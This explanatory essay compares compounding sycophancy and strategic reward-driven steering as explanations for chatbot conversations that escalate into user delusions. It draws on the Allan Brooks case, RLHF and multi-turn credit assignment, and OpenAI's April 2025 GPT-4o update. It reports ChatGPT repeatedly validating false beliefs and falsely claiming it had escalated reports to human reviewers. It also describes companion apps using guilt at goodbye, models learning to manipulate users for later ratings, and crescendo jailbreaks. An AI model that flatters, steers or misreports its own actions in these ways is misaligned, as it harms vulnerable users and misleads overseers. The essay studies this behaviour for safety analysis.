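# Compounding sycophancy and strategic steering as explanations of escalating chatbot conversations

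## What conversational escalation is and how an assistant produces its replies

Conversational escalation occurs when the beliefs expressed in a conversation become more extreme or more confident over its turns. A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the assistant. Escalation can also happen between two people, but the subject drew wide attention in 2025, when some users of AI chatbots developed delusions over weeks of conversation that wrecked marriages or put them in hospital. Some people call these episodes "AI delusions" or "spirals" (Michigan Public, 2026), and the press often calls them "AI psychosis". Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, consider that last label too strong because the reported cases mostly lack the hallucinations and disordered thought of a psychotic illness.

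Escalation is a broader term than any of these, and it applies whether or not the claims involved are true. It includes a student growing more certain of a correct proof over twenty turns, which is no cause for concern. Escalation is worrying when confidence grows without additional evidence.

### The Brooks conversation

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of the New York Times report that made the case known. After his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about the number pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi more fully. Three weeks later, he believed that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation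 beam, and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next.

The steps in between were smaller. Brooks and the chatbot named the supposed discovery "chronoarithmics". According to Futurism, ChatGPT then offered as "proof" a code-breaking feat that never happened. The conversation turned from mathematics to a supposed threat to the security of the world's computer systems. When Brooks asked what was going on, ChatGPT replied that he was "changing reality — from your phone." He began sending warnings to everyone he could find. At other points the chatbot treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he could not die, and urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

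Brooks's confidence did not rise steadily. New York Times reporters counted more than 50 times when he asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and each time it assured him that everything was real. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally ended his belief.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, went through the full transcripts with Brooks's permission for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). They contain more than a million words. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. These tools include classifiers, programs that label whether a message shows a trait such as over-validation of the user. Adler complained to Nolan that OpenAI could detect the over-validation but had not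 connected the signal to anything that would act on it.

Adler also documented that when Brooks saw through the story and wanted to report the conversation, ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the matter inside OpenAI, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT could do neither. The replies were convincing enough that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered whether someone had added the feature since he left. A chatbot's account of its own workings is therefore weak evidence about them.

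### How the model writes each reply

ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models, programs that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. At each turn, the chat software gives the model the earlier messages of the conversation (the history), followed by the user's newest message. The model writes one reply, token by token, and stops. At the next turn, the software sends all of this again, along with the model's reply and the user's next message.

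So the model's own earlier words become input. Suppose that in its tenth reply an assistant calls a user's idea groundbreaking. When it writes the eleventh, its input includes that praise, and a plausible continuation is more of the same. The user's words influence the model in the same way. Brooks once mistyped the name of his theory, "chronoarithmics", as "chromoarithmics", and ChatGPT carried on with the misspelling, as Futurism noted. This shows how readily the model adopted the latest wording in the conversation, even for the name of a theory that was supposedly vital to the world's safety.

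Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that the model adapts its output to patterns in the preceding text without further training. According to Nicholls and colleagues' summary of the research, models give such material more weight as it accumulates, and it can eventually override patterns from their original training. People who attack chatbots exploit the same property. In a "crescendo" attack, the attacker starts with harmless requests and gradually escalates them, building on the model's previous answers, until the model writes something it would have refused at the start. Users like Brooks are not attacking the chatbot, but their conversations can escalate in a similar way. According to Longreads (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on the chatbot Claude's behaviour at its developer, Anthropic, said that chatbots can find it hard to recognise when a long conversation has become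 absurd.

A model can reread only what fits in its context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once. The first version of ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, about 3,000 words, so the opening of a conversation no longer fit after a handful of exchanges. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that Nicholls and colleagues link to several documented cases, has a window of 128,000 tokens. At the same ratio, that is about 94,000 words, less than a tenth of what Brooks and ChatGPT wrote. In a very long exchange, "the history" therefore means whatever still fits, plus any notes that the product's memory feature carries over from earlier sessions. The growth of these windows matters because a chatbot limited to the latest 3,000 words could hardly have kept up a shared story for three weeks.

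### Policy, reward and human feedback

The trained model can be thought of as a rule, called the policy, that maps each history to a reply. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the policy is strictly a set of probabilities, where π(y | h) is the probability of writing reply y after history h. In ordinary use, the policy stays fixed during a conversation. Unless the company swaps in a new version, a chatbot that behaves differently in week three than on day one does so because h has changed.

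Training changes π. A developer first trains the model to predict large amounts of text, then adjusts it by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more probable. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply in open-ended conversation, so developers turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same history and pick the better one, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards the model assigns to A and B. If the rewards are equal, the predicted split is even, and if r_A is higher by 1, about 73% of people are predicted to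 prefer A.

A small bias in the raters' choices carries over into the model. If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 60% of the time, the reward model fitted to their choices will score the flattering reply about 0.4 higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards flattery on every topic where the pattern holds, even though no rater asked for it. Whether a reply can also be rewarded for what the user does several turns later depends on how the developer set up the training.

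### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

Sycophancy is agreeing with or validating the user when correction or qualification is needed. Anthropic researchers documented it systematically in language models in 2022. The standard early reference is a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which found it in five AI assistants. The paper traced part of it to human feedback, because people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored such an answer higher. Sycophancy is common in escalating conversations. In the chat logs that 19 users shared with Stanford University researchers, chatbots displayed it in more than 70% of their messages.

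The second half of the definition matters because agreement is not itself a fault. When Brooks asked about pi and got a correct explanation, or when a user rightly says that a bill contains an error and the assistant confirms it, the agreement is warranted. Judging a reply sycophantic therefore requires a standard outside the conversation. Mathematics provides one for mathematical claims. Questions of conduct are harder, and researchers have used other people's judgment. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment that compared chatbot answers with those from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One person had left rubbish hanging on a tree branch in a park without bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for having looked for a bin, while the favoured human answer was that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their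 rubbish home. A forum's majority can also be wrong, so such a difference is better evidence of a general tendency than of an error in any one reply.

A reply can also be warm without agreeing with the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model answer to a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply takes his fear seriously and offers ways to calm down, but it also states plainly that no aircraft can take or insert a thought. A crude measure of validation would miss this distinction, and automated measures do make such mistakes. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on distinguishing engagement from deference, gives examples in which a language model acting as judge marked a reply as validating when it criticised the user. In one, the reply told a user to let his sister grieve in her own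 way, and the judge counted the sympathy for the sister as validation. Anyone who counts validating messages in a transcript has to specify whom each message validates and what it validates about them.

Sycophancy may be more than one trait. Nicholls and colleagues use a distinction between agreement sycophancy, which is open praise and affirmation, and perspective sycophancy, in which the model adopts the user's view of the world without saying so. The two do not always occur together. A reply that contains no compliment but works out the next step of the user's theory as though it were established could escalate a conversation as much as one that calls the user a genius.

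### How many people it affects

The most cited figure comes from OpenAI. On 27 October 2025, the company estimated that about 7 in every 10,000 people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency, as did about 1 message in 10,000. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, according to Santa Clara University's commentary, so City AM's *ChatGPT* put the number of users showing such signs at roughly 560,000 a week.

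That number is less reliable than its precision suggests. With events this rare, false positives can outnumber real cases. If one person in 10,000 has a condition and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, the test will flag about ten healthy people for each sick one. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods changed. Georgetown Law points out that the company did not describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates. The estimate is also more than a year old and covers models that OpenAI has since replaced.

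A more serious problem is that the estimate counts users who show signs of illness, whatever the cause. It includes people who were already manic before opening the app, and may miss someone in the first week of a decline like Brooks's who is excited about a formula but otherwise well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with Claude, is somewhat more relevant because it examines the assistant's part in the exchange. It found a severe potential for disempowerment, which includes distorting the user's picture of reality, in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But this figure measures potential rather than actual harm, and a rate per conversation does not convert into a rate per user. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that it is not yet possible to separate the delusions that chatbots cause from those they worsen or merely accompany.

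The other figure is a count of people who came forward. The Pulitzer Center reports that Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old Canadian, started the Human Line Project as a support group for people who had been through delusional spirals with chatbots, and that Brooks now helps moderate its meetings. The group had gathered 414 cases by the spring of 2026, according to Audience Intelligence, which cites a BBC investigation. Unlike the OpenAI estimate, this count is made up of identifiable people whose stories others can examine. But it is a poor measure of scale, because it leaves out everyone who never heard of the group and grows with publicity. One of the group's moderators joined after he recognised himself in the newspaper article about Brooks.

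These counts don't show why the assistants wrote what they wrote. Brooks asked ChatGPT why and, by his account in The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, it answered that keeping the user engaged came before everything else. But ChatGPT also invented reports to OpenAI when he asked it for help, and its answer may be another reply that suited his mood. The transcript shows that Brooks grew more certain and that the assistant reassured him whenever he wavered, but it leaves open whether the assistant just agreed too often or had learned to steer him.

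## Stating the two explanations so that they predict different things

People often state the compounding sycophancy and strategic steering explanations so loosely that any transcript would confirm both. Stated precisely, they predict different model behavior when an experimenter changes the history, the user or the length of the conversation.

### The compounding account

On the compounding account, escalation is the cumulative result of turn-by-turn agreement, and the model doesn't choose any reply for its later effects. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of such a conversation. The sycophantic chatbot in it only validates what the user has just said and has no "goal" of convincing her of anything. If she ends up certain of something false, the paper calls that an emergent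 result "rather than a planned outcome". A 2025 post on the internet forum LessWrong, *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, argues that a model trained on people's approval loses touch with reality and drags other people with it.

Training can produce this agreement without any information about later turns. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy rises when sycophantic replies are more common among the high-scoring replies a model already writes than among its replies overall. If 30% of a model's answers to some kind of question flatter the user, but 50% of its highest-scoring answers do, training will raise the overall share above 30%.

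*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which calls for training assistants on users' long-term well-being, adds that small nudges can change a user's beliefs and habits if repeated often enough. It also says that turn-level reward favours "keeping the thread going", which could fit either explanation. Raters may simply like replies that invite more conversation, in which case immediate approval is enough to explain the invitations, as in compounding sycophancy. But if an invitation is rewarded only because the user stays, the reward comes from later turns, which would fit strategic steering.

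The compounding account contains two loops that can run separately. One is in the user, who grows more confident after each agreement and returns with a bolder claim. This can happen even if the model doesn't change. An assistant that endorses seven claims in ten on both the first day and the twentieth could still lead a user to much bolder claims, and a researcher who measured only its rate of sycophancy would find no change.

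In the other loop, the model grows more agreeable as agreement fills the history, even if the user doesn't change. If an experimenter sent a model the same list of user messages every time, this loop would make its replies more agreeable as the list went on. There is some evidence for this loop. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) put personal-advice questions to models with and without earlier interactions in view, and found that including them often increased sycophancy. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation, SycEval, in which models that had once given in to a user's assertion often kept seeking agreement in later turns.

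In a real conversation the loops feed each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe the full circuit: the chatbot's validation strengthens the user's belief, the user writes the stronger belief into the conversation, and that text shapes the chatbot's next replies. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, split the circuit into four paths and name each one:

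- belief reinforcement, from the chatbot's messages to the user's later ones
- belief mirroring, from the user's messages to the chatbot's
- belief entrenchment, from the user's messages to the user's own later ones
- self-consistency maintenance, from the chatbot's messages to its own later ones

Mehta and colleagues also point out that repeated agreement does not always produce much influence. Influence accumulates only if the effect of one message lasts until the next. Suppose each agreement adds one unit of influence, and half of the running total fades before the next agreement. The total then never passes two units. If only a tenth fades each time, it climbs towards ten. Anyone who explains a three-week spiral by compounding is therefore claiming that the effects of agreement fade slowly or that agreement becomes more frequent.

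"Agreement" has to include building on and praising what a user says, as well as saying yes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots commonly rephrased what a user had said and then extended it, and that 37.5% of their messages credited the user with something of grand significance. One user wondered whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might be evidence against its sentience. The chatbot called this "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy." Extending a user's idea can look like steering because it introduces a new one. But users may enjoy the extension as soon as they read it, and if they do, the compounding account covers it.

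The strength of the model's loop varies across models. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, ran 16-turn conversations between six models and simulated users, which were language models playing people in distress. When the simulated user also held a delusion, the models became much less likely to direct the person to help. This failure tracked how far a model had accepted the user's premises, rather than how warmly it had responded to the user's feelings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns, while the three smallest open models did so in 53% to 61%. If a model rarely endorses anything false, the conversation history contains little agreement for the loop to build on, so compounding in one model is weak evidence of compounding in another.

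### The steering account

In *Folie à Machine*, another LessWrong discussion, someone remarks that a chatbot, unlike a cult leader or a scammer, "has no agenda of its own (right…?)". The person replying accepts that chatbots rarely write things that would put a user on guard, then considers what beliefs would result if chatbots really did optimise for each user's weak points.

On the steering account, the policy has learned replies that raise reward at later turns by changing the user. This requires that training credited the earlier reply with the later reward, and that the later reward came from a change in the user. A clarifying question can slightly lower approval at the current turn and raise it at the next, but it does this by giving the model information, so it is not steering.

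Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the idea with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health raised that satisfaction more than reminding her of them did. Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the request. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, make the same kind of claim about chatbots that they trained on simulated users' ratings. These chatbots learned to nudge undecided users towards harmful acts that would raise those users' later ratings.

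*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between a system having an incentive to behave in some way and the system acting on that incentive. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise hidden. It is pursued if the system engages in the behaviour. Data showing that flattered users come back more often would establish that an incentive is present, but the steering explanation also requires that the model pursue it.

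Planned steering is a stronger form of the account, in which the model itself represents the later effect of a reply and chooses the reply for that effect. Compare two waiters who joke with customers early in the meal. One picked up the habit because evenings with jokes brought better tips, while the other jokes in order to get a better tip. They behave the same way until the restaurant replaces tips with a fixed service charge. Then the second waiter stops joking and the first carries on, at least for a while. Formal definitions of intention similarly depend on whether an agent would still act the same way if the act no longer affected the outcome. To test a chatbot this way, we can tell it something new about the consequences of a reply and see whether the reply changes without retraining.

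A plan may not be detectable from the wording of the replies. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a language model to be sycophantic in three different styles, one of which they call "strategic ingratiation". A classifier given only the text identified the style 57.8% of the time, while simple classifiers using the model's internal activity separated the styles perfectly from the fourteenth layer of the network onwards. This shows that similar replies can come from distinguishable internal states. It is not evidence of planned steering, because strategic ingratiation in their sense is flattery that seeks social reward and involves no calculation about later turns.

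### An example with two replies

Suppose a user tells an assistant that he may have found a new pattern in the digits of pi, and training reinforces one of two replies. In reply V (validation), the assistant calls the idea brilliant. In reply S (steering), it calls the idea promising but warns that experts tend to dismiss outsiders, so he should work it out with the assistant first.

V earns approval of 0.8 now. By the next turn the user has already heard the praise, so whatever the assistant writes earns 0.5. S earns only 0.6 now, because the user was hoping for plain praise, but it leaves him with one collaborator he trusts, so the next reply earns 0.9.

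A policy trained on the present turn alone will favour V, which earns 0.8 against S's 0.6. A policy trained on the sum of both turns will favour S, which totals 1.5 against V's 1.3. Developers often discount later reward, so let w be the weight on the next turn. V is then worth 0.8 + 0.5w and S is worth 0.6 + 0.9w. The two are equal at w = 0.5, and S is worth more at any higher weight.

Carroll and colleagues' paper contains a starker version. An AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob initially dislikes it. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so every later exposure scores +100. Over more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to expose him every time. This is because each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time. If every step were scored by his original preferences, the best policy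 would be to leave him alone. In this respect, multi-turn training is most dangerous when later scores come from the person the earlier replies have changed.

A reply with S's numbers can still be good. A tutor who withholds an answer today and gets thanked for it tomorrow also takes a small loss followed by a larger gain. This is why Anderson and colleagues want developers to reward delayed outcomes such as reduced regret. Their proposal would give honest pushback a chance to score well, but the longer reward horizon would also leave more room for steering. The result would depend largely on whether the later score measures how well the user is doing or how pleased he is.

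If V earned 0.9 at the next turn instead of 0.5, it would beat S at every weight, with a total of 1.7 against 1.5 when both turns count in full. The policy trained on one turn and the policy trained on two would both choose V, so no amount of observation in this situation would tell them apart.

This second case may well be the common one. If praise makes a user surer of his idea, he may enjoy the next round of praise even more, which would raise V's later score from 0.5 to 0.9. So the conversations in which flattery works best, which are also the ones newspapers report, are a poor place to look for the difference between the two explanations. An experimenter has to find or build situations where the reply that pleases the user most now is not the one that leads to the highest score later.

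### Predictions

Both accounts assume that the assistant's replies influence the user. Both could be wrong about a particular case if, as Mehta and colleagues note, the user would have followed the same path whatever the chatbot wrote. Where the replies do influence the user, the accounts predict the following.

| What to look at | Compounding account | Steering account |
|---|---|---|
| The first reply, before there is any history | The model's ordinary level of sycophancy | The steering move can already appear, since all the later turns remain to repay it |
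| Deleting earlier agreement from the history | The next reply becomes less agreeable | The move persists, as long as the remaining text shows what kind of user this is |
| Direction of drift when the user starts out undecided | Towards whichever view the user happens to voice first | Towards whichever view earned more later reward in training |
| Giving up approval now | Only by mistake | Yes, when the later gain is large enough |
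| A conversation that is known to be ending | No change | Costly moves stop if no turns remain to repay them; if the user might still stay, the model tries to keep them |
| Users who react alike now, but only some of whom will reward the move later | The same reply to both | The move goes to the users who will reward it |

Giving up approval is the most telling of these because a policy trained only on the present turn gains nothing by it. Still, one reply that gives up approval is weak evidence. Krueger and colleagues note that a behaviour can occur incidentally when nothing rewards it, and a clarifying question may also lower approval. The case for steering is stronger if the model gives up approval reliably, and if it stops doing so when the experimenter removes the later reward from training.

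The first reply is weaker evidence of which explanation is right. A very sycophantic model will flatter the user heavily from the start without planning ahead, and a steering model may need several turns to infer what sort of user it has.

Deleting the model's earlier agreement from the history tests only how that agreement directly affects the model's later replies. A real user still remembers the agreement, and his next message will reflect the confidence he got from it. A clean test therefore also has to hold the user's messages fixed.

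The direction of drift can help distinguish the two explanations. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, an undecided user whose chatbot always validates her ends up certain of whichever opinion she voiced first. If a model instead moved all undecided users the same way, that would count against pure compounding, but it would support steering only if the shared direction was one that earned more later reward. Models can have shared tendencies for other reasons. In the discussion under *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, one commenter observed that GPT-4o kept returning to certain themes and symbols, such as recursion and a small triangle, in chats with different people. A model could pick up such themes from the text it learned to predict, without any reward for changing anyone.

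The most suggestive evidence about endings comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. According to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), a working paper co-written by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that many of these apps answered a user's goodbye with emotionally manipulative tactics. Users stayed longer, in some cases with 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. A guilt-inducing farewell seems to gain an app little except more turns. Still, reward at later turns is only one possible source of the behaviour, since a developer could have written it into the chatbot's instructions, or the model could have learned it from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. A goodbye also differs from a fixed last message because the user might still stay, so steering can still earn reward on later turns. When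 the next reply is certain to be the last, there is no later reward to earn, and a steering policy should stop making moves that sacrifice reward on the current reply. A policy that steers from habit may continue anyway unless its training included recognisable endings, whereas a planning model could stop when told plainly that the conversation is about to end.

Williams and colleagues' best-known result is that a model learned to give harmful advice to the 2% of users who would reward it while treating everyone else properly. But each of those training conversations was a single exchange, so the model had learned which users would approve immediately. A policy that optimizes only the current turn can learn that too. The comparison between users in the last row of the table therefore needs users who react the same way now and differ only later.

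### When both are true

Training on later reward can create a habit that then compounds. Suppose multi-turn training taught a model to tell users that outsiders won't understand their ideas, because simulated users who believed this rated later replies more highly. After release, the model says this to a real user in its third reply. The statement is now in the conversation history, which makes the model more likely to repeat it. The user also talks to fewer people and becomes more receptive to it.

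An experimenter who deleted the line from the history would see the later replies improve and might conclude that this was only compounding. Another who looked only at the training would call it steering. Both would be partly right, because later reward explains why the policy has the habit, and the history explains why the habit grows in this conversation. A fresh chat would stop the growth but leave the habit in place for the next user, so the two causes need different remedies.

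The mixture can arise even when training scores one reply at a time. Krueger and colleagues trained simple systems to optimize only for the present step, then added an outer procedure that regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Some of the systems began to optimize for later steps. A company that tests two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that retains more users selects in a similar way, though far more weakly.

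*AI-Induced Psychosis*, an essay on the companion website to the 2025 AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes something close to the mixed case. It says that models "steer" in directions nobody intended but do not appear to be strategic about causing as much psychosis as possible. For example, when ChatGPT has a strong hold over a hedge fund manager, it doesn't get him to pay vulnerable people to chat with it more. The essay instead finds local behaviour that routinely pushes in the same direction. This is good evidence against a consistent aim that reaches beyond the conversation, but a model could still have learned moves whose benefit comes three turns later, since that would require no such aim.

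### Strategic does not mean conscious

In the steering account, a reply is "strategic" if it depends on its later effects. A chess program that gives up a pawn to win a rook five moves later is strategic in this sense. Preparing for such a move, or for planned steering by a chatbot, doesn't require deciding whether the system has experiences. A model represents a later effect if something in its internal activity carries information about that effect and influences the reply.

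Dohnány and colleagues use words like "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand for the capacity to play a character who has beliefs. *Speaking to No One* (2026) argues that a chatbot can stabilise a user's delusion "without belief, intention, or experiential stake". Everything in the table is compatible with a chatbot having no experience, but the claim that it has no intention goes further, because a model that chose its replies by their later effects would have an intention in the formal sense even if it felt nothing.

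## Checking what training rewarded and over how many turns

The steering account includes the claim that training strengthened a model's earlier reply because of reward that arrived later. If the training could not have done this, the account fails for that model, however manipulative its transcripts look. To check, an investigator needs to know how many later turns count when training scores a reply (the reward horizon) and which replies training strengthens when a reward arrives (credit assignment).

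### How a reward reaches a reply

Single-turn training starts from stored conversations. The training program cuts one off after a user's message, and the text up to that point becomes the history. The policy writes several replies to the history, and a reward model or other scorer rates each one. No user ever answers these replies. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the program subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score to get that reply's advantage. Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable.

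The policy is therefore maximizing

J₁ = average of r(h, y)

where r(h, y) is the score of reply y to history h. Because the histories come from a fixed collection, a reply earns nothing by making the user easier to please at the next turn. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, call this a contextual bandit, the standard term for a problem in which each choice pays off at once and has no effect on the next one. They point out that such training gives a policy no incentive to gather information, for example by asking a clarifying question, since the benefit comes only after the user has answered.

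In multi-turn training, the policy writes a first reply, a simulated user answers it, the policy replies to the longer history, and so on until the conversation contains T replies. The policy now maximizes

J_T = average of [r(h₁, y₁) + r(h₂, y₂) + … + r(h_T, y_T)] / T

Each history after the first contains the policy's previous reply and the user's answer to it. The first reply affects what the user writes next, which is part of h₂, so it also affects how high the second reply can score on approval.

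The program then has to divide the credit among the replies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses about the simplest method possible. Its policy plays a counsellor and writes up to four replies to a simulated patient. The program averages the scores of those replies, compares the average with the averages of other conversations from the same starting point, and applies the resulting advantage to every reply in the conversation.

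In the earlier example about the digits of pi, validation (V) scored 0.8 and the next reply scored 0.5, while steering (S) scored 0.6 and the next reply scored 0.9. If the program samples one conversation of each kind, the group average in single-turn training is 0.7, so V has an advantage of +0.1 and S has −0.1, and training weakens S. In multi-turn training, the conversation that opens with S averages 0.75 and the one that opens with V averages 0.65, so both replies in the S conversation have an advantage of +0.05. Training then strengthens S, even though users liked it less when they read it.

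This kind of credit is crude, because a poor reply in an otherwise good conversation becomes more probable along with the rest. These errors average out only over many conversations, and the problem gets worse as the horizon grows. Anderson and colleagues note that distant feedback is sparse and noisy, so training tends to follow whatever signal is dense and available. Even if a developer added users' satisfaction a month later to the reward, the resulting policy might still be shaped mostly by immediate approval.

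Some developers train on a conversation's total score rather than its mean, which matters when conversations vary in length. Suppose three replies score 0.7 each and a fourth would score 0.6. Adding the fourth raises the total from 2.1 to 2.7 but lowers the mean from 0.7 to 0.675. As long as scores are positive, training on totals rewards a reply for keeping the user talking, while training on means does so only if the extra replies score above the average.

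The label "multi-turn" doesn't show what training rewarded or over how many turns. A program can run whole conversations and still credit each reply only with its own score. The model then trains on conversation histories it helped write, but with the same reward horizon as in single-turn training.

### Who gives the later scores

As the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed, reward from later turns encourages steering when earlier replies have changed the person who gives it. Carroll and colleagues call this "real-time reward". The system maximizes the sum of R_θt over the turns, where θ_t is the user's state of mind at turn t. "Initial reward" instead scores every turn by the user's state of mind at the start, θ₀.

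One theorem about real-time reward concerns a simplified user who has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed user than it ever could from the unchanged one, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes him. The system gives up reward once to change him and gains at every later turn.

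How long a training conversation must be to reward steering depends on how much approval the move loses at first and how much it gains later. Suppose a steering move lowers approval by 0.2 now and raises the score of each later reply by 0.05. The gains match the loss after four later replies and exceed it from the fifth. In Baldo and colleagues' conversations, at most three replies follow the opening one, so the move would regain at most 0.15 and training would discourage it. Short training conversations therefore cannot directly reward a plan that takes three weeks, but they can reward a move whose gains exceed its loss within a turn or two, and the policy might then repeat that move for three weeks.

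Initial reward removes the direct gain from converting the user, but it can cause what Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer learns the preferences of a user called Charlie and then trains the chatbot over long conversations to satisfy them. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Lock-in could keep a user in a delusion he already has, and this would be hard to distinguish from steering using the transcript alone.

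A short horizon doesn't rule out influence either. The paper gives the example of clickbait. A misleading headline earns a click now but loses trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only the next click will choose it. A longer horizon would take the lost trust into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that ordinary human feedback resembles a "final reward", because the rater judges the reply after reading it. The reply can therefore earn a better rating by persuading the rater, whether through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving something out. So a policy trained on single replies can learn to influence people when doing so raises approval immediately, but this training doesn't directly reward influence that lowers approval first.

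### Later reward in single-turn training

Raters' expectations are one way that later turns can indirectly affect a policy trained one turn at a time. A psychologist comparing two replies to a patient may prefer the one that ends with a question because she expects it to get the patient talking. The reward model fitted to her choices will score questions highly, and single-turn training will teach the policy to ask them. The score reflects how she expects the patient to respond, even though the patient's actual response never affects it.

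The user's reaction alone can't confirm the steering account's most telling prediction, that the model will give up approval now in exchange for approval later. A policy trained on psychologists' preferences might ask a question that annoys the patient, which would look like a sacrifice to an observer. But the reward model would score the question highly at once, so the policy would give up no training reward. A tester therefore has to measure both the user's reaction and the reward used to train the model.

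A real user's rating of one message can depend on the messages before it. Someone may give the fortieth message a thumbs-up because the earlier ones convinced him that he is a genius. If the developer applies that rating only to the fortieth message, training doesn't reward the earlier messages, but it does teach the policy how to talk to people who already believe they are geniuses. If the developer applies a conversation's ratings to all its messages, training also rewards the earlier flattery and is in effect multi-turn.

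The remaining route is selection between finished models. Krueger and colleagues studied it with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step, so constant cooperation earns an average of 0 and constant defection −0.5. Learners that optimized only the present step nearly always defected, which was the correct choice for that objective. When the researchers began replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, cooperation often took over, especially when the population was large and the copying frequent. The reward had not changed, but the copying favoured learners whose earlier moves had left them better off.

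Some learners cooperated without any such selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, the learners settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time, although only the present step counted. These learners mostly repeated their previous move, so when they cooperated, they also tended to receive the benefit of having cooperated a step earlier, and Q-learning credited that benefit to the current move.

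Thumbs-up data could cause a similar confusion. If flattering replies occur mostly in conversations where earlier flattery has already pleased the user, the ratings will exaggerate how much users like the latest flattering reply. Comparing several replies to the same history, as GRPO does, avoids this problem as long as the scores are sound. But if the scores come from a reward model fitted to ratings from many different conversations, they may contain the same error.

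Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing people a topic raised their interest in it, and people who liked what they saw visited more often, so some drift was inevitable. When the researchers repeatedly selected the recommenders that best predicted clicks, users' interests drifted faster and further. This additional drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit this effect. Moving learners between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier moves, worked as a remedy in the prisoner's dilemma but failed here.

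### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case in which users' later behaviour affected which model they got. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's longer account, reports that the new version not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier the same week, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

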